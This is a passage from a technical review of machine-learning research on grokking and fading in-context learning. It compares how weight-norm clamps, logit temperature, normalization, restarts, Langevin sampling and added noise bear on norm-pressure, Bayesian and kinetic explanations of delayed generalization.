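| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every held norm, although a few runs at 1.30 had not by the 30,000-step limit. In a finer sweep of ten norms, the switch time rose roughly exponentially up to 1.25, multiplying by about 2.1 for each extra 10% of norm. At 1.30 the switch came about 30% sooner than this trend predicts. When Truong and colleagues measured each norm relative to its usual value for that modulus, the exponent was nearly the same for four moduli from 41 to 71. With modulus 31, however, networks held at 0.85 memorized the training set but did not grok in the time allowed, perhaps because the generalizing solution needs a minimum norm to form efficiently.

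A high norm is unlikely to delay grokking simply by acting as a low learning rate, although large weights do change direction more slowly for a given step size. In the table, raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 reduces the relative size of each step by a factor of only 1.5, but delays grokking 19-fold at η = 0.001. Raising the learning rate eightfold at a fixed norm speeds up grokking at most about threefold. The repeated rescaling doesn't explain the delay either, since networks clamped at their usual norm grokked at about the usual time.

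Changing the weight norm doesn't have much effect on the switch time unless the norm stays at its new value. Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm, and then let training continue freely. The optimizer had plenty of time to restore the norm, and the median switch time stayed within about 15% of normal.

Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, found a similarly modest effect by giving a partly trained network the norm of another network that had started from a different seed. This moved the delay only about 30% of the way towards the other network's delay. Truong also transplanted the direction of the weights, meaning their relative sizes and signs. In all 40 combinations, the final network's set of rotation frequencies resembled that of whichever network had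 supplied the direction. The norm affected when a network generalized but not which version of the rotation strategy it used. (Since the comparison was between generalizing solutions, it leaves open whether norm affects the choice between generalizing and memorizing.)

Truong and colleagues concede that holding the norm low has the same effect as stronger weight decay. They argue that the delays at high norms are different because no setting of λ reaches those norms. But they compared only values of λ from 1 to 8, and their own unclamped networks grokked at a norm of about 63 when λ was 0.3, which is also the norm of the networks clamped at 1.15. Comparing the switch times of the two groups would show whether clamping reveals anything that weak decay does not.

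### Rounding errors at high norms

The results at the highest norms may partly come from rounding errors. In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong repeated two conditions with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. At 1.15 times the usual norm, the switch times were similar, at 12,160 and 12,750 steps. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit networks grokked after about 25,400 steps, but the 64-bit networks had not grokked by step 60,000. Softmax collapse affected 31% of the training examples in the 32-bit runs.

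If the exponential trend had continued, the 64-bit networks would have grokked after about 26,000 steps. The true delay may therefore rise faster than exponentially at high norms, rather than level off as the original experiments suggested. It is unclear why rounding errors would make grokking happen earlier here, when Prieto and colleagues found that these errors stop networks without weight decay from generalizing. Until someone repeats the whole sweep with 64-bit numbers, the exponential law is reliable only up to about 1.15.

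### Whether the norm has to fall

The follow-up also includes a cleaner test of whether the norm has to shrink before a network groks. Truong trained networks freely for 800 steps, by which time they had memorized the training set, then copied each one into four runs. With modulus 59, the copies that continued freely took another 4,225 steps to grok. Those with the norm held at its current value took 7,200, and those held at a norm 1.15 times lower took 1,525. Those held at a norm 1.15 times higher took 24,162, but this figure is doubtful because it closely matches the 32-bit delay at 1.25 times the usual norm. All 12 seeds grokked in every condition.

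So the norm does not have to keep falling after memorization, but grokking comes sooner if it does. This counts against Kataria's conjecture that networks generalize once the norm has dropped to between 30% and 50% of its value at memorization. Networks of this size memorized at around step 175, and weight decay alone could not have halved the norm by step 800. If the conjecture were right, holding the norm constant from step 800 should have prevented grokking. Kataria based the conjecture on 14 unclamped runs, and the norm fell steadily before the switch in all of them. The speed of that fall predicted the switch time, but the norm at memorization did not.

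### The effective logit scale

A higher norm usually means larger scores, so the clamp changes both. To separate them, Truong divided the scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before they reached the loss function. This changes the scores but not the norm, because the temperature is not a weight. If the right answer leads by 16, for example, the loss is about 0.0000001. A temperature of 1.7 reduces the lead to 9.4 and raises the loss to about 0.00008, which leaves more loss for training to reduce.

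The effective logit scale in these experiments is the average length of the vector of scores after this division, measured when the network groks. The table shows how it changed in runs with modulus 59, with 12 seeds per row.

| Held norm, relative to usual | Temperature | Effective logit scale | Median switch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
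| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm delayed grokking by 8,925 steps. Interpolating between the rows to the original logit scale of 23.9 gives a switch time of about 5,170 steps, so restoring the scale removes 83% of the added delay. With modulus 97, it removes 89%. Memorization took 175 to 250 steps at every temperature, so changing the temperature did not simply speed up all of training.

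Truong then combined four fixed norms with three temperatures. The effective logit scale alone explained 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the switch time, and adding the norm raised this by only one or two percentage points. With modulus 59 and a logit scale of 19.6, networks grokked after 2,125 steps at the usual norm and 2,475 steps at a norm 10% higher. When the temperature was instead fixed at 1.3, the same rise in norm more than doubled the switch time.

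The 97% figure is weaker evidence than the temperature experiment, because the logit scale at grokking is partly a result of how training went, whereas in the temperature experiment the experimenter set the scale. The figure also describes runs where only the norm and the temperature varied. When Truong moved some of the norm from the input layer to the output layer and kept the total constant, the switch time fell from 3,962 to 2,862 steps, though the logit scale hardly changed. Larger shifts altered it by a factor of up to 2.2.

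The size of the outputs predicts the delay better than the total norm does, even when the norm is adjusted for the temperature. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1.5 has the same effect on the outputs as dividing the last layer by 1.5, but the last layer holds only part of the norm. If its share is the same in the clamped network as in the unshifted one, dividing it by 1.5 would lower the total norm from about 62.7 to 59. That would undo less than half of the increase from 54.5, yet the temperature removed most of the delay.

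The delay also depends on the loss function. Under squared error, a network that answers correctly has to produce scores of a particular size, so the logit scale stayed near one and the temperature could barely change it. Holding the norm 15% higher still delayed grokking, but by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 instead of 3.4. Truong does not identify what causes the remaining delay.

### Networks with and without normalization

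Layer normalization, which most transformers use, rescales a network's internal activations to a standard size, so the scale of the weights before it hardly matters. Truong and colleagues compared a one-layer attention model with and without it. Without normalization, raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.15 times its usual value increased the median switch time from 718 to 73,966 steps, a much steeper effect than in the two-layer network. With normalization, clamping any one group of weights changed the switch time by at most a factor of about two. The total norm at grokking also varied considerably across settings. Only the norm of the final layer, which comes after the last normalization, stayed nearly constant.

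The temperature effect also appeared in an attention model without normalization, where a temperature of 1.7 cut the switch time at the higher norm from about 16,100 to 3,500 steps. But the model's scores were so erratic that Truong did not estimate how much of the delay came from the logit scale.

Bounding a network's activations directly can nearly eliminate the delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a network that fixes the length of its internal activations and output vectors and uses a constant temperature. It generalized after about 820 passes through the data on average without weight decay, compared with more than 51,000 for networks with standard normalization. Bounding the output layer alone did not remove the delay, so the size of the scores probably doesn't fully explain it. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) examines a related design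 in 960 runs and finds that the speed-up depends on how its components interact. Both designs constrain the activations and leave the weight norm free, so neither study replicates the clamp.

Truong and colleagues also learned less from the clamp on a different task, sparse parity. Clamping the norm high gave the same results as reducing weight decay, so the clamp had no separate effect to explain. They suspect that sparse parity has generalizing solutions at many different norms, whereas those for modular addition have nearly the same norm.

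### Other experiments that control the norm

Most of the clamp evidence comes from one group. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) is the closest to an independent replication, though Howe thanks Truong for feedback that influenced the experiments' controls. Howe held the norm of a one-layer transformer at values between 35 and 70 while it learned addition modulo 97. Each extra 10 units of norm multiplied the switch time by about 31. The attention model of Truong and colleagues implies a factor of about 65 for the same increase, which is reasonably close given the different modulus. Howe used only three seeds per norm, and no network at the highest norms grokked within the limit of 50,000 passes, so 31 is a lower bound.

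A high norm does not always cause a long delay. In a companion study, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) added a second loss that pulls together the internal representations of sums with the same answer. This raised the norm from about 50 to 105–150, but 22 of 30 networks still generalized within the limit. Howe also forced 15 networks with only the ordinary loss to follow the same norms step by step, and none generalized.

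The effect of the added loss depended on how it grouped the training examples. None of 20 networks generalized when it grouped them at random, but 14 of 15 did when it grouped them by their difference instead of their sum, though usually no faster than normal. Sums and differences can use the same rotations, so grouping by difference probably helped the network build suitable features. Both the random and the useful groupings kept the scores from growing out of control, so moderate scores were not enough for generalization. The exponential law therefore describes the effect of the norm under the ordinary loss, and a different loss can largely override that effect. In Howe's clamp experiment, the same helpful loss reduced the effect of 10 extra units of norm from a factor of at least 31 to a factor of 1.22.

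Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that grokking follows a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's internal representations vary across directions. To prevent the fall, they mixed each example's representation with 10% of another's during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, from an average of 14,360. When they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed its normal course, the delay was 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 networks grokked.

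They conclude that entropy matters more than the norm. But the control shows only that blending can delay grokking without an abnormal norm. The norm changed during training as it normally would, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is held high or low. They also acknowledge that blending may affect the gradients and the optimizer's running estimates in other ways. A feed-forward network in this study never grokked with modulus 41, while those in the clamp experiments did, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

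Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, studied λ in networks learning whether two integers are both even or both odd. After memorization, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value for the whole delay, without being held fixed. They briefly raised or lowered λ at many points, restored it, and recorded when each network generalized. Early in the delay, the change had no consistent effect. Later, but still long before test accuracy rose, stronger decay made generalization happen sooner and weaker decay postponed it.

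Weight decay can therefore affect the timing even when the switch doesn't require a large drop in total norm. This is probably because decay removes norm from some parts of the network while the loss gradient restores it in others, as in the example where parts with norms of 48 and 14 swap sizes. Measuring the norm of each part during these changes would test this explanation.

### What the clamp means for each explanation

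Networks still grokked when their total weight norm was held fixed, which rules out any theory in which that norm must fall first. At least up to 1.15 times the usual norm, the fixed value affected how quickly networks generalized but not whether they eventually did. This supports a kinetic account of the switch time, provided that the speed of learning depends on the size of the scores.

Circuit efficiency still matters when the weight norm is fixed, because a solution that produces larger scores per unit of norm has a lower loss. Suppose there are two possible answers, and at a norm of 20 a memorizing circuit scores the right answer 5 points above the wrong one, while a generalizing circuit scores it 12.8 points above. Their losses are about 0.007 and 0.000003, so the loss gradient can favour the generalizing circuit without any weight penalty.

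At a norm of 40, the leads are 20 and 51. The generalizing circuit still has the lower loss, but the difference is only 0.000000002, about three million times smaller than before. This could explain why a high norm slows the switch and why a higher temperature, which reduces the leads, speeds it up. The measured delays grew by far less than a factor of three million, perhaps because Adam rescales small gradients. On this view, the more efficient circuit wins, and the size of the scores affects how quickly it wins.

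The two interventions don't rule out the Bayesian explanation either, because both change the posterior. In a network with many weights, holding the norm at R is almost the same as using a Gaussian prior whose variance is R² divided by the number of weights. The two-layer network with modulus 59 has about 88,000 weights, so a norm of 54.6 corresponds to a typical weight of 0.18, and a norm of 71 to 0.24. Raising the norm by 30% therefore increases the prior variance by 69%. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities the network assigns to the answers, and therefore the likelihood.

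A Bayesian could predict that networks will grok later at combinations of norm and temperature where the posterior log-odds of the generalizing solution are lower. Those odds can in principle be estimated for each combination, but neither of the two clamp papers does so. Even if the prediction held, it would not explain the delay within a run, because the posterior stays the same throughout.

### A clamp for fading in-context learning

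All of these experiments use small networks that switch towards generalization, mostly on modular arithmetic. No one appears to have published an experiment that holds the weight norm fixed while in-context learning fades, where the switch is away from generalization.

The task that Singh and colleagues used in 2023 would suit a fixed-norm experiment. An experimenter could train a network until in-context learning peaks, copy it, and continue training the copies without a weight penalty, holding each copy's norm at a different value. The existing tests with relabelled and missing characters would show which strategy each copy was using. Layer normalization can make the total norm almost irrelevant, so the experimenter would have to use a network without it, or vary the temperature or the norm of the final layer instead.

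If in-context learning needs less norm than memorization, as Singh and colleagues concluded, it should persist when the norm is held low and fade when it is held higher. But a low norm might only slow memorization. Training other networks at the same held norms on the in-weights-only data, as with selective weight decay, would measure that slowdown. If in-context learning persisted long after memorization should have taken over, even allowing for the slowdown, the norm would be affecting which strategy the network ends up using and not just the timing.

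Clamping parts of the network separately would test the model of Nguyen and Reddy, in which copying fades only if there is some weight penalty on attention, however small. A clamp on the whole network can take the place of that penalty, because growth in the memorizing layers forces the attention weights to shrink. A clamp on the attention layers alone would not force them to shrink, so in this model copying should remain strong inside the network, even if the memorized scores eventually grow large enough to outweigh it. Nguyen and Reddy note that the effect of a penalty on each part of a real transformer is hard to disentangle, and separate clamps would make this easier.

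## Change the starting point and the noise

An experimenter can also keep the task, the penalty and the norm fixed and change only where training starts or how random it is. Neither the posterior nor the lowest penalized loss depends on the path training took. The Bayesian and norm-pressure explanations therefore both predict that two networks with the same design, data and penalty will end up with the same solution, provided that training reaches the posterior or the lowest penalized loss. Under the kinetic explanation, the two networks may end up with different solutions, because what a network learns first changes the gradients for everything it learns later.

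Training is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the starting point or the order of learning, even with the same data and settings. The ungrokking experiments gave one example.

### Starting from the later solution

Singh and colleagues ran this kind of test in their 2025 study of fading in-context learning. The later strategy in their two-picture task uses memory to choose among the labels in the input, and they call it context-constrained in-weights learning. To produce this strategy alone, they trained a network on inputs that always contained the right label but never a picture matching the query, so copying was useless and only memory helped. They saved copies of the network at many points and continued training each one on the ordinary data, which allow both strategies.

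Copies from early in that run showed a brief rise in in-context learning before the memory-based strategy took over. Copies from later in the run, when that strategy had fully formed, never developed in-context learning, although networks trained on the same data normally do.

A kinetic account explains this easily, because memory had already removed the error that would have driven the network to learn copying. A Bayesian account can explain it too, but only if the earlier inputs count as evidence. If only the ordinary data counted, in-context learning should have appeared in every copy of the network. When all the inputs count, the memory-only data had already shifted the log-odds towards the later solution. The early copies had not yet seen enough evidence to justify memorizing 12,800 labels, so we would expect in-context learning to rise briefly in them.

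A fairer test would train two networks on the same data in opposite orders, one starting with the memory-only data and the other with the ordinary data. The order does not affect the posterior, so if the networks still used different strategies after both had stopped changing, training would be path-dependent in a way that no choice of prior could explain.

Restarts can also mislead if the optimizer carries over its stored averages. Adam keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, and at the usual settings the average of squares reaches back about 1,000 steps. If a network has fitted its data so well that its gradients are almost zero, and the experimenter then changes the data, the stored average of squares is far too small, and Adam's steps can grow to about 6.5 times their normal size within a dozen steps. Clearing the averages prevents this. Singh and colleagues do not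 say whether they cleared them, but leftover averages are unlikely to be why in-context learning never appeared. At 32 inputs per step, 1,000 steps cover only 32,000 inputs, while in-context learning took around 3 million to become established in the original run.

### A toy model with two strategies

Singh and colleagues' toy model helps to show when the starting point should matter. It has four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent adjusts towards target values. The fast strategy uses a, b and c, and the slow one uses d, b and c. The shared lists stand for the second layer of the real network, which both strategies use. The loss is

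(error of fast strategy + μ)·(error of slow strategy) + α·(size of a)²·(size of d)².

The offset μ makes the fast strategy slightly worse in the end, and α sets how strongly a and d compete. Both were 0.1 in the main simulations. The lists a, b and c had 20 numbers each and d had 160, which made the second strategy slower to learn.

Suppose we scale everything so that a missing strategy has an error of 1. The loss is then (0 + 0.1)·1 = 0.1 when the fast strategy is complete and d is zero, and 0 when the slow strategy is complete and a is zero. From the fast strategy, the loss falls as soon as d grows, so training moves the model away from it. A model that starts with the slow strategy stays there. Both starting points therefore end at the slow strategy, as they would under a posterior that favours it.

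If μ is zero, both strategies reach a loss of 0, so the model keeps the fast one. For both solutions, C is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rescaling the lists against each other leaves the loss unchanged in two of the 220 directions, so the loss rises in the other 218 and C = 109. The leading terms of the Bayesian formula therefore favour neither solution, and speed alone is enough to decide the outcome.

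Both explanations also predict that in-context learning will persist in real networks when the matching picture is identical to the query. Singh and colleagues found this even in 12-layer transformers, where in-context learning normally fades much more slowly. When the pictures are identical, the memory-based strategy no longer has a lower loss, so gradient descent does not move the network toward it, and a posterior does not favor it because its extra complexity brings no better fit.

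If a network starts with the memory-based strategy and then trains on identical pictures, the kinetic explanation predicts that it will keep that strategy, because copying would not lower its loss. The Bayesian explanation predicts that it will eventually switch to in-context learning, which is simpler and equally accurate. This restart would be more informative than the one on ordinary data, where both explanations predict the later strategy.

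A similar restart could help explain why some of Carroll and colleagues' networks never left the generalizing predictor. Because their task lists are nested, an experimenter could take a network that had memorized 128 tasks and gradually add new ones until it was training on 362. If it kept memorizing and had a lower loss than the original 362-task network, then training had failed to reach a better solution that the original network had the capacity for. If it drifted back to the generalizing predictor, limited capacity or a preference for simplicity would be a more likely explanation.

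### Blocking the early strategy

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues test two other explanations for why in-context learning appears at all. One is that the network must learn in context before it can reach the later strategy. They stopped the first layer's attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, from attending to the previous item. This made copying impossible, but the later strategy emerged on nearly the same schedule.

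Alternatively, the random starting weights may happen to lie close to an in-context solution. Researchers identified three first-layer heads that copying relied on, switched them off and retrained the network from the same starting weights. In-context learning still appeared, a little later than before, and faded somewhat more slowly.

The unchanged schedule in the blocking experiment is hard to reconcile with a literal Bayesian account of the timing. Normally the memory-based strategy has to beat copying, which is almost as accurate. With copying blocked, it only has to beat guessing between two labels, which has a loss of 0.69 nats per input. Suppose the memory-based strategy's complexity C is 1,000 higher than either alternative's, and copying's loss is 0.01 nats per input higher than the memory-based strategy's. The posterior then switches after about 1.4 million inputs when copying is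 available, but after only 14,000 when it isn't.

Kinetic models in which the early strategy uses up the error signal also predict an earlier switch, though not necessarily one this much earlier. The result fits best with a late strategy that grows at its own pace, perhaps because Adam enlarges weak gradients. But the late strategy also uses the first layer, so the block may have slowed it and hidden some of the speed-up.

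Learning one strategy can also help a network learn another. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only in-context learning could solve, learning stalled for a long time. The networks learned quickly if the second-layer and output weights were fixed at their values from the end of an ordinary run, in which the memory-based strategy had won. Weights from the memory-only run also worked, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million inputs into training. Earlier weights were not yet useful for copying, and later ones had probably become too specialized. The speed at which one strategy develops can therefore depend on how far another has developed, which a model with two independent growth rates would not capture.

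### Replacing the optimizer with a sampler

Langevin sampling is gradient descent with added noise. Write U(w) for the negative log posterior from the section on priors, n·L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2s²). Each step is

w ← w − η·(gradient of U) + √(2ητ)·z,

where z is a fresh standard Gaussian number for every weight. The sampling temperature τ sets the amount of noise (it has nothing to do with the temperature that divides a network's scores). At τ = 1, with small steps and a long enough run, the sampler visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. At τ = 0 it is ordinary gradient descent on the penalized loss.

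Averaging the loss over n examples instead of summing it requires a learning rate n times as large for the same movement. With 3,830 examples and a learning rate of 0.001 on the average loss, the noise added to each weight at each step is small, about √(0.002/3,830), or 0.0007.

If the sampler reaches the same solution as ordinary training but without the delay, the posterior can explain the final solution, while the delay comes from the optimizer. If the sampler settles on a different solution, ordinary training is either unfinished or path-dependent. If the sampler is also delayed, the result is harder to interpret, because only the sampler's final distribution is Bayesian. The time it takes to reach that distribution depends on kinetics, as it does for any other optimizer.

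A sampler may also never reach the posterior. If a barrier in U separates two solutions, the time to cross it grows roughly as the exponential of the barrier's height divided by τ. A barrier of only 0.01 in average loss becomes 38 nats with 3,830 examples, which multiplies the waiting time by more than 10¹⁶. A sampler that starts among the memorizing solutions could therefore appear to have converged while still being far from the posterior. The usual precaution is to start some runs from each solution and trust the result only if they agree.

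The sampler that Carroll and colleagues used to estimate C avoids this problem because it has an added term that pulls the weights back towards the trained network, to keep them from crossing to another solution. Comparing two solutions then depends on the large-n formula, so anything the formula leaves out can make the comparison wrong.

### Training and sampling in a network with 18 weights

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison. Its network is trained to compress six features into two hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. Only one feature is active in each input. The network represents each feature as an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five features and ignores one, while a hexagon represents all six.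 The hexagon has lower loss (0.048 against 0.069) but is more complex (C = 8.5 against 7).

The formula from singular learning theory predicts that the posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 training examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, they found the change between 600 and 700. The network has only 18 weights and biases, few enough for thorough sampling, so the agreement is good evidence that the formula describes the posterior.

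Chen and colleagues then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The runs moved through several four-cornered solutions, and some went on to the pentagon, but they saw none go from pentagon to hexagon. One set of runs lasted about 225,000 steps. They note that the change might still happen with a low probability per step.

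Some runs did leave the pentagon, but they moved to a variant in which the network always outputs the average value of the ignored feature. The variant has the same C as the hexagon and a higher loss (0.062), so by the leading terms of the formula, the hexagon should have the higher posterior probability at every dataset size. These runs seem to have moved to the variant because it was an improvement that training could reach from the pentagon.

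Chen and colleagues conclude that switches in training and switches in the posterior are not necessarily related. They conjecture only that every switch in training has a counterpart in the posterior, and their analysis was inconclusive for two of the switches they observed. Even if the conjecture is true, finding the counterpart of a late switch would be weak evidence about its cause, because gradient descent lowers the loss regardless of the posterior, and solutions with lower loss are often more complex.

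### Sampling the copying network

Agreement between a sampler and an optimizer is convincing only if they could have produced different results. In their copying task, Lavie and colleagues got matching results from Langevin sampling and Adam, but they started every Langevin run from a solution that Adam had already found. In theory the starting point doesn't affect the final distribution, but it may affect the results of a run of limited length.

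Lavie and colleagues also compared the theory directly with networks trained by Adam, using ten networks for each amount of data. With standard softmax attention, every run reached the lowest loss, which is evidence that the random starting weights didn't matter. With linear attention, a simplified version that omits the softmax, the runs split into two groups with different losses, and the main results include only the group with the lower loss. Selecting runs by their loss, rather than by whether they matched the theory, is fair for testing a theory of the posterior, but the excluded runs are examples of path dependence.

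If a noisy sampler runs forever before the noise is removed, it finds the best solution, but if the noise is removed first, it can stay in a worse solution forever. Ordinary training is closer to the second case, so a correct theory of the posterior can still fail to predict what a particular run does.

### Grokking as slow relaxation

A liquid that cools too quickly to form an orderly crystal can get stuck as a disordered glass, which may creep towards a more stable arrangement for a very long time. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) suggest that grokking is similar, with training loss corresponding to energy and fast memorization to rapid cooling.

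To test this, they estimated how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy, using a one-layer transformer and three arithmetic tasks modulo 67. An ordinary sampler would spend nearly all its time in the largest regions, so theirs records the combinations it has visited and pushes the weights towards others. This makes it less likely to get stuck, but the map for addition took 60 million updates, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours.

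These maps are the evidence for the earlier point that generalizing solutions take up more of weight space than memorizing ones. At low training loss, this held for x + y and the harder x² + y, and the volume did not shrink at any point between memorizing and generalizing. For x³ + xy² + y, which the network never learned to generalize, even the largest regions had poor test accuracy. Volume therefore correctly predicted which tasks the network would eventually grok, which supports a Bayesian account of the end state.

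Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking does not involve crossing a barrier, but Rubin and colleagues had earlier trained two-layer networks with Langevin dynamics and found a barrier between memorizing and generalizing states. Both may be right, since the networks and tasks differ. A map with only two coordinates can also hide barriers, because two networks with nearly the same loss and accuracy may lie far apart in weight space, with no easy route between them.

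Zhang and colleagues also turned their sampler into an optimizer, WanD, which uses only the training loss and adds noise. On modular addition, it largely removed the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. The norm rose throughout and ended near 175, so this is another case where a network generalized without a falling norm.

WanD and AdamW both generalized after about 2,000 steps, so WanD's delay between fitting the training data and generalizing must have been shorter mainly because it took longer to fit the data, rather than because it escaped from memorization faster. This fits the comparison with slow cooling. The length of the delay can also be misleading, because an optimizer can shorten it without generalizing any sooner. WanD isn't a posterior sampler either, since it pushes the network away from losses it has already visited, and it was unstable near generalization.

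### Adding noise at a fixed clock

The cleanest way to vary noise is to train on the whole dataset at every step and add random numbers to the weights. This keeps the number of steps, the examples, η and λ the same. The table shows what each explanation predicts when there is more noise but the network can still fit its data. It splits the kinetic explanation into two cases, since a strategy may be late either because it grows slowly or because the network has to escape from the earlier strategy.

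| Explanation | Grokking on a fixed training set | Fading in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Norm pressure | Later, if noise keeps the norm high | No clear prediction |
| Bayesian | End state shifts towards larger volumes; no prediction for the delay | Later, in proportion to τ |
| Kinetic, slow growth | Little change | Little change |
| Kinetic, slow escape | Much sooner | Much sooner |

In the Bayesian formula for fading in-context learning, sampling at temperature τ replaces n·L with (n/τ)·L, which is equivalent to having n/τ examples. Doubling τ therefore doubles the number of examples needed before the more accurate, more complex solution becomes the more probable one. If noise instead helps the network escape its earlier solution, as in the kinetic explanation, raising τ would reduce that number, so varying τ could separate the two explanations.

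Changing the batch size is a less reliable way to vary the noise, partly because it disturbs the clocks. In grokking, smaller batches may also add very little noise during the delay. The noise from small batches comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, and those gradients almost vanish once the network has memorized the training set.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports grokking experiments with full-batch training on x² + y modulo 67, averaged over 20 runs. Adding noise of 0.01 to every weight shortened the delay before generalization compared with plain Adam. So did randomly swapping 1% of the weights within a layer whenever the network's path became nearly straight. With swapping and no weight decay, networks generalized after about 650 steps, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW with weight decay.

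Swapping weights within a layer doesn't change its norm, so the swaps can't have worked by shrinking the weights directly. The added noise should have raised the norm, because noise of 0.01 per step, if nothing opposes it, moves each weight by about 0.3 in 1,000 steps. Both results agree with the earlier evidence that grokking doesn't require the norm to fall first.

These results fit slow escape better than slow growth, but the speed-up has another possible cause. Scrambling some of the weights damages the memorized answers, which raises the training loss and restores the gradients that had nearly vanished. The network may then learn the general rule faster without having to escape from anything. Lowering the scores of an undisturbed network until its loss matched that of the disturbed one would help tell the two explanations apart. If the undisturbed network generalized just as early, the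 size of the gradients would be enough to explain the speed-up.

The noise was also too strong to sample the posterior. With about 3,100 training examples and a learning rate of 0.01, Langevin sampling at τ = 1 would use noise of about 0.0025. The noise used was 0.01, four times as large, which corresponds to τ = 16, or to a posterior based on only about 200 examples. This comparison is approximate, because Adam rescales the gradients but not the added noise, and without weight decay there is no Gaussian prior on the weights.

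*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* also used much weaker noise, 0.00001 per weight, to see whether identical copies of a network would drift apart. Copies made at the start of training did, but those made after 100 or 1,000 steps stayed almost identical for a long time. The paper compares this with ageing in glasses, which respond more slowly the longer they have existed. But the weights were also moving far less by then. Their typical movement over 20 steps fell from about 1 early in training to about 0.01 after 100 steps, and eventually to 0.0001. Copies that hardly move will stay alike whether or not anything confines them, so showing confinement would require pushing the copies apart by a known distance and seeing whether they return.
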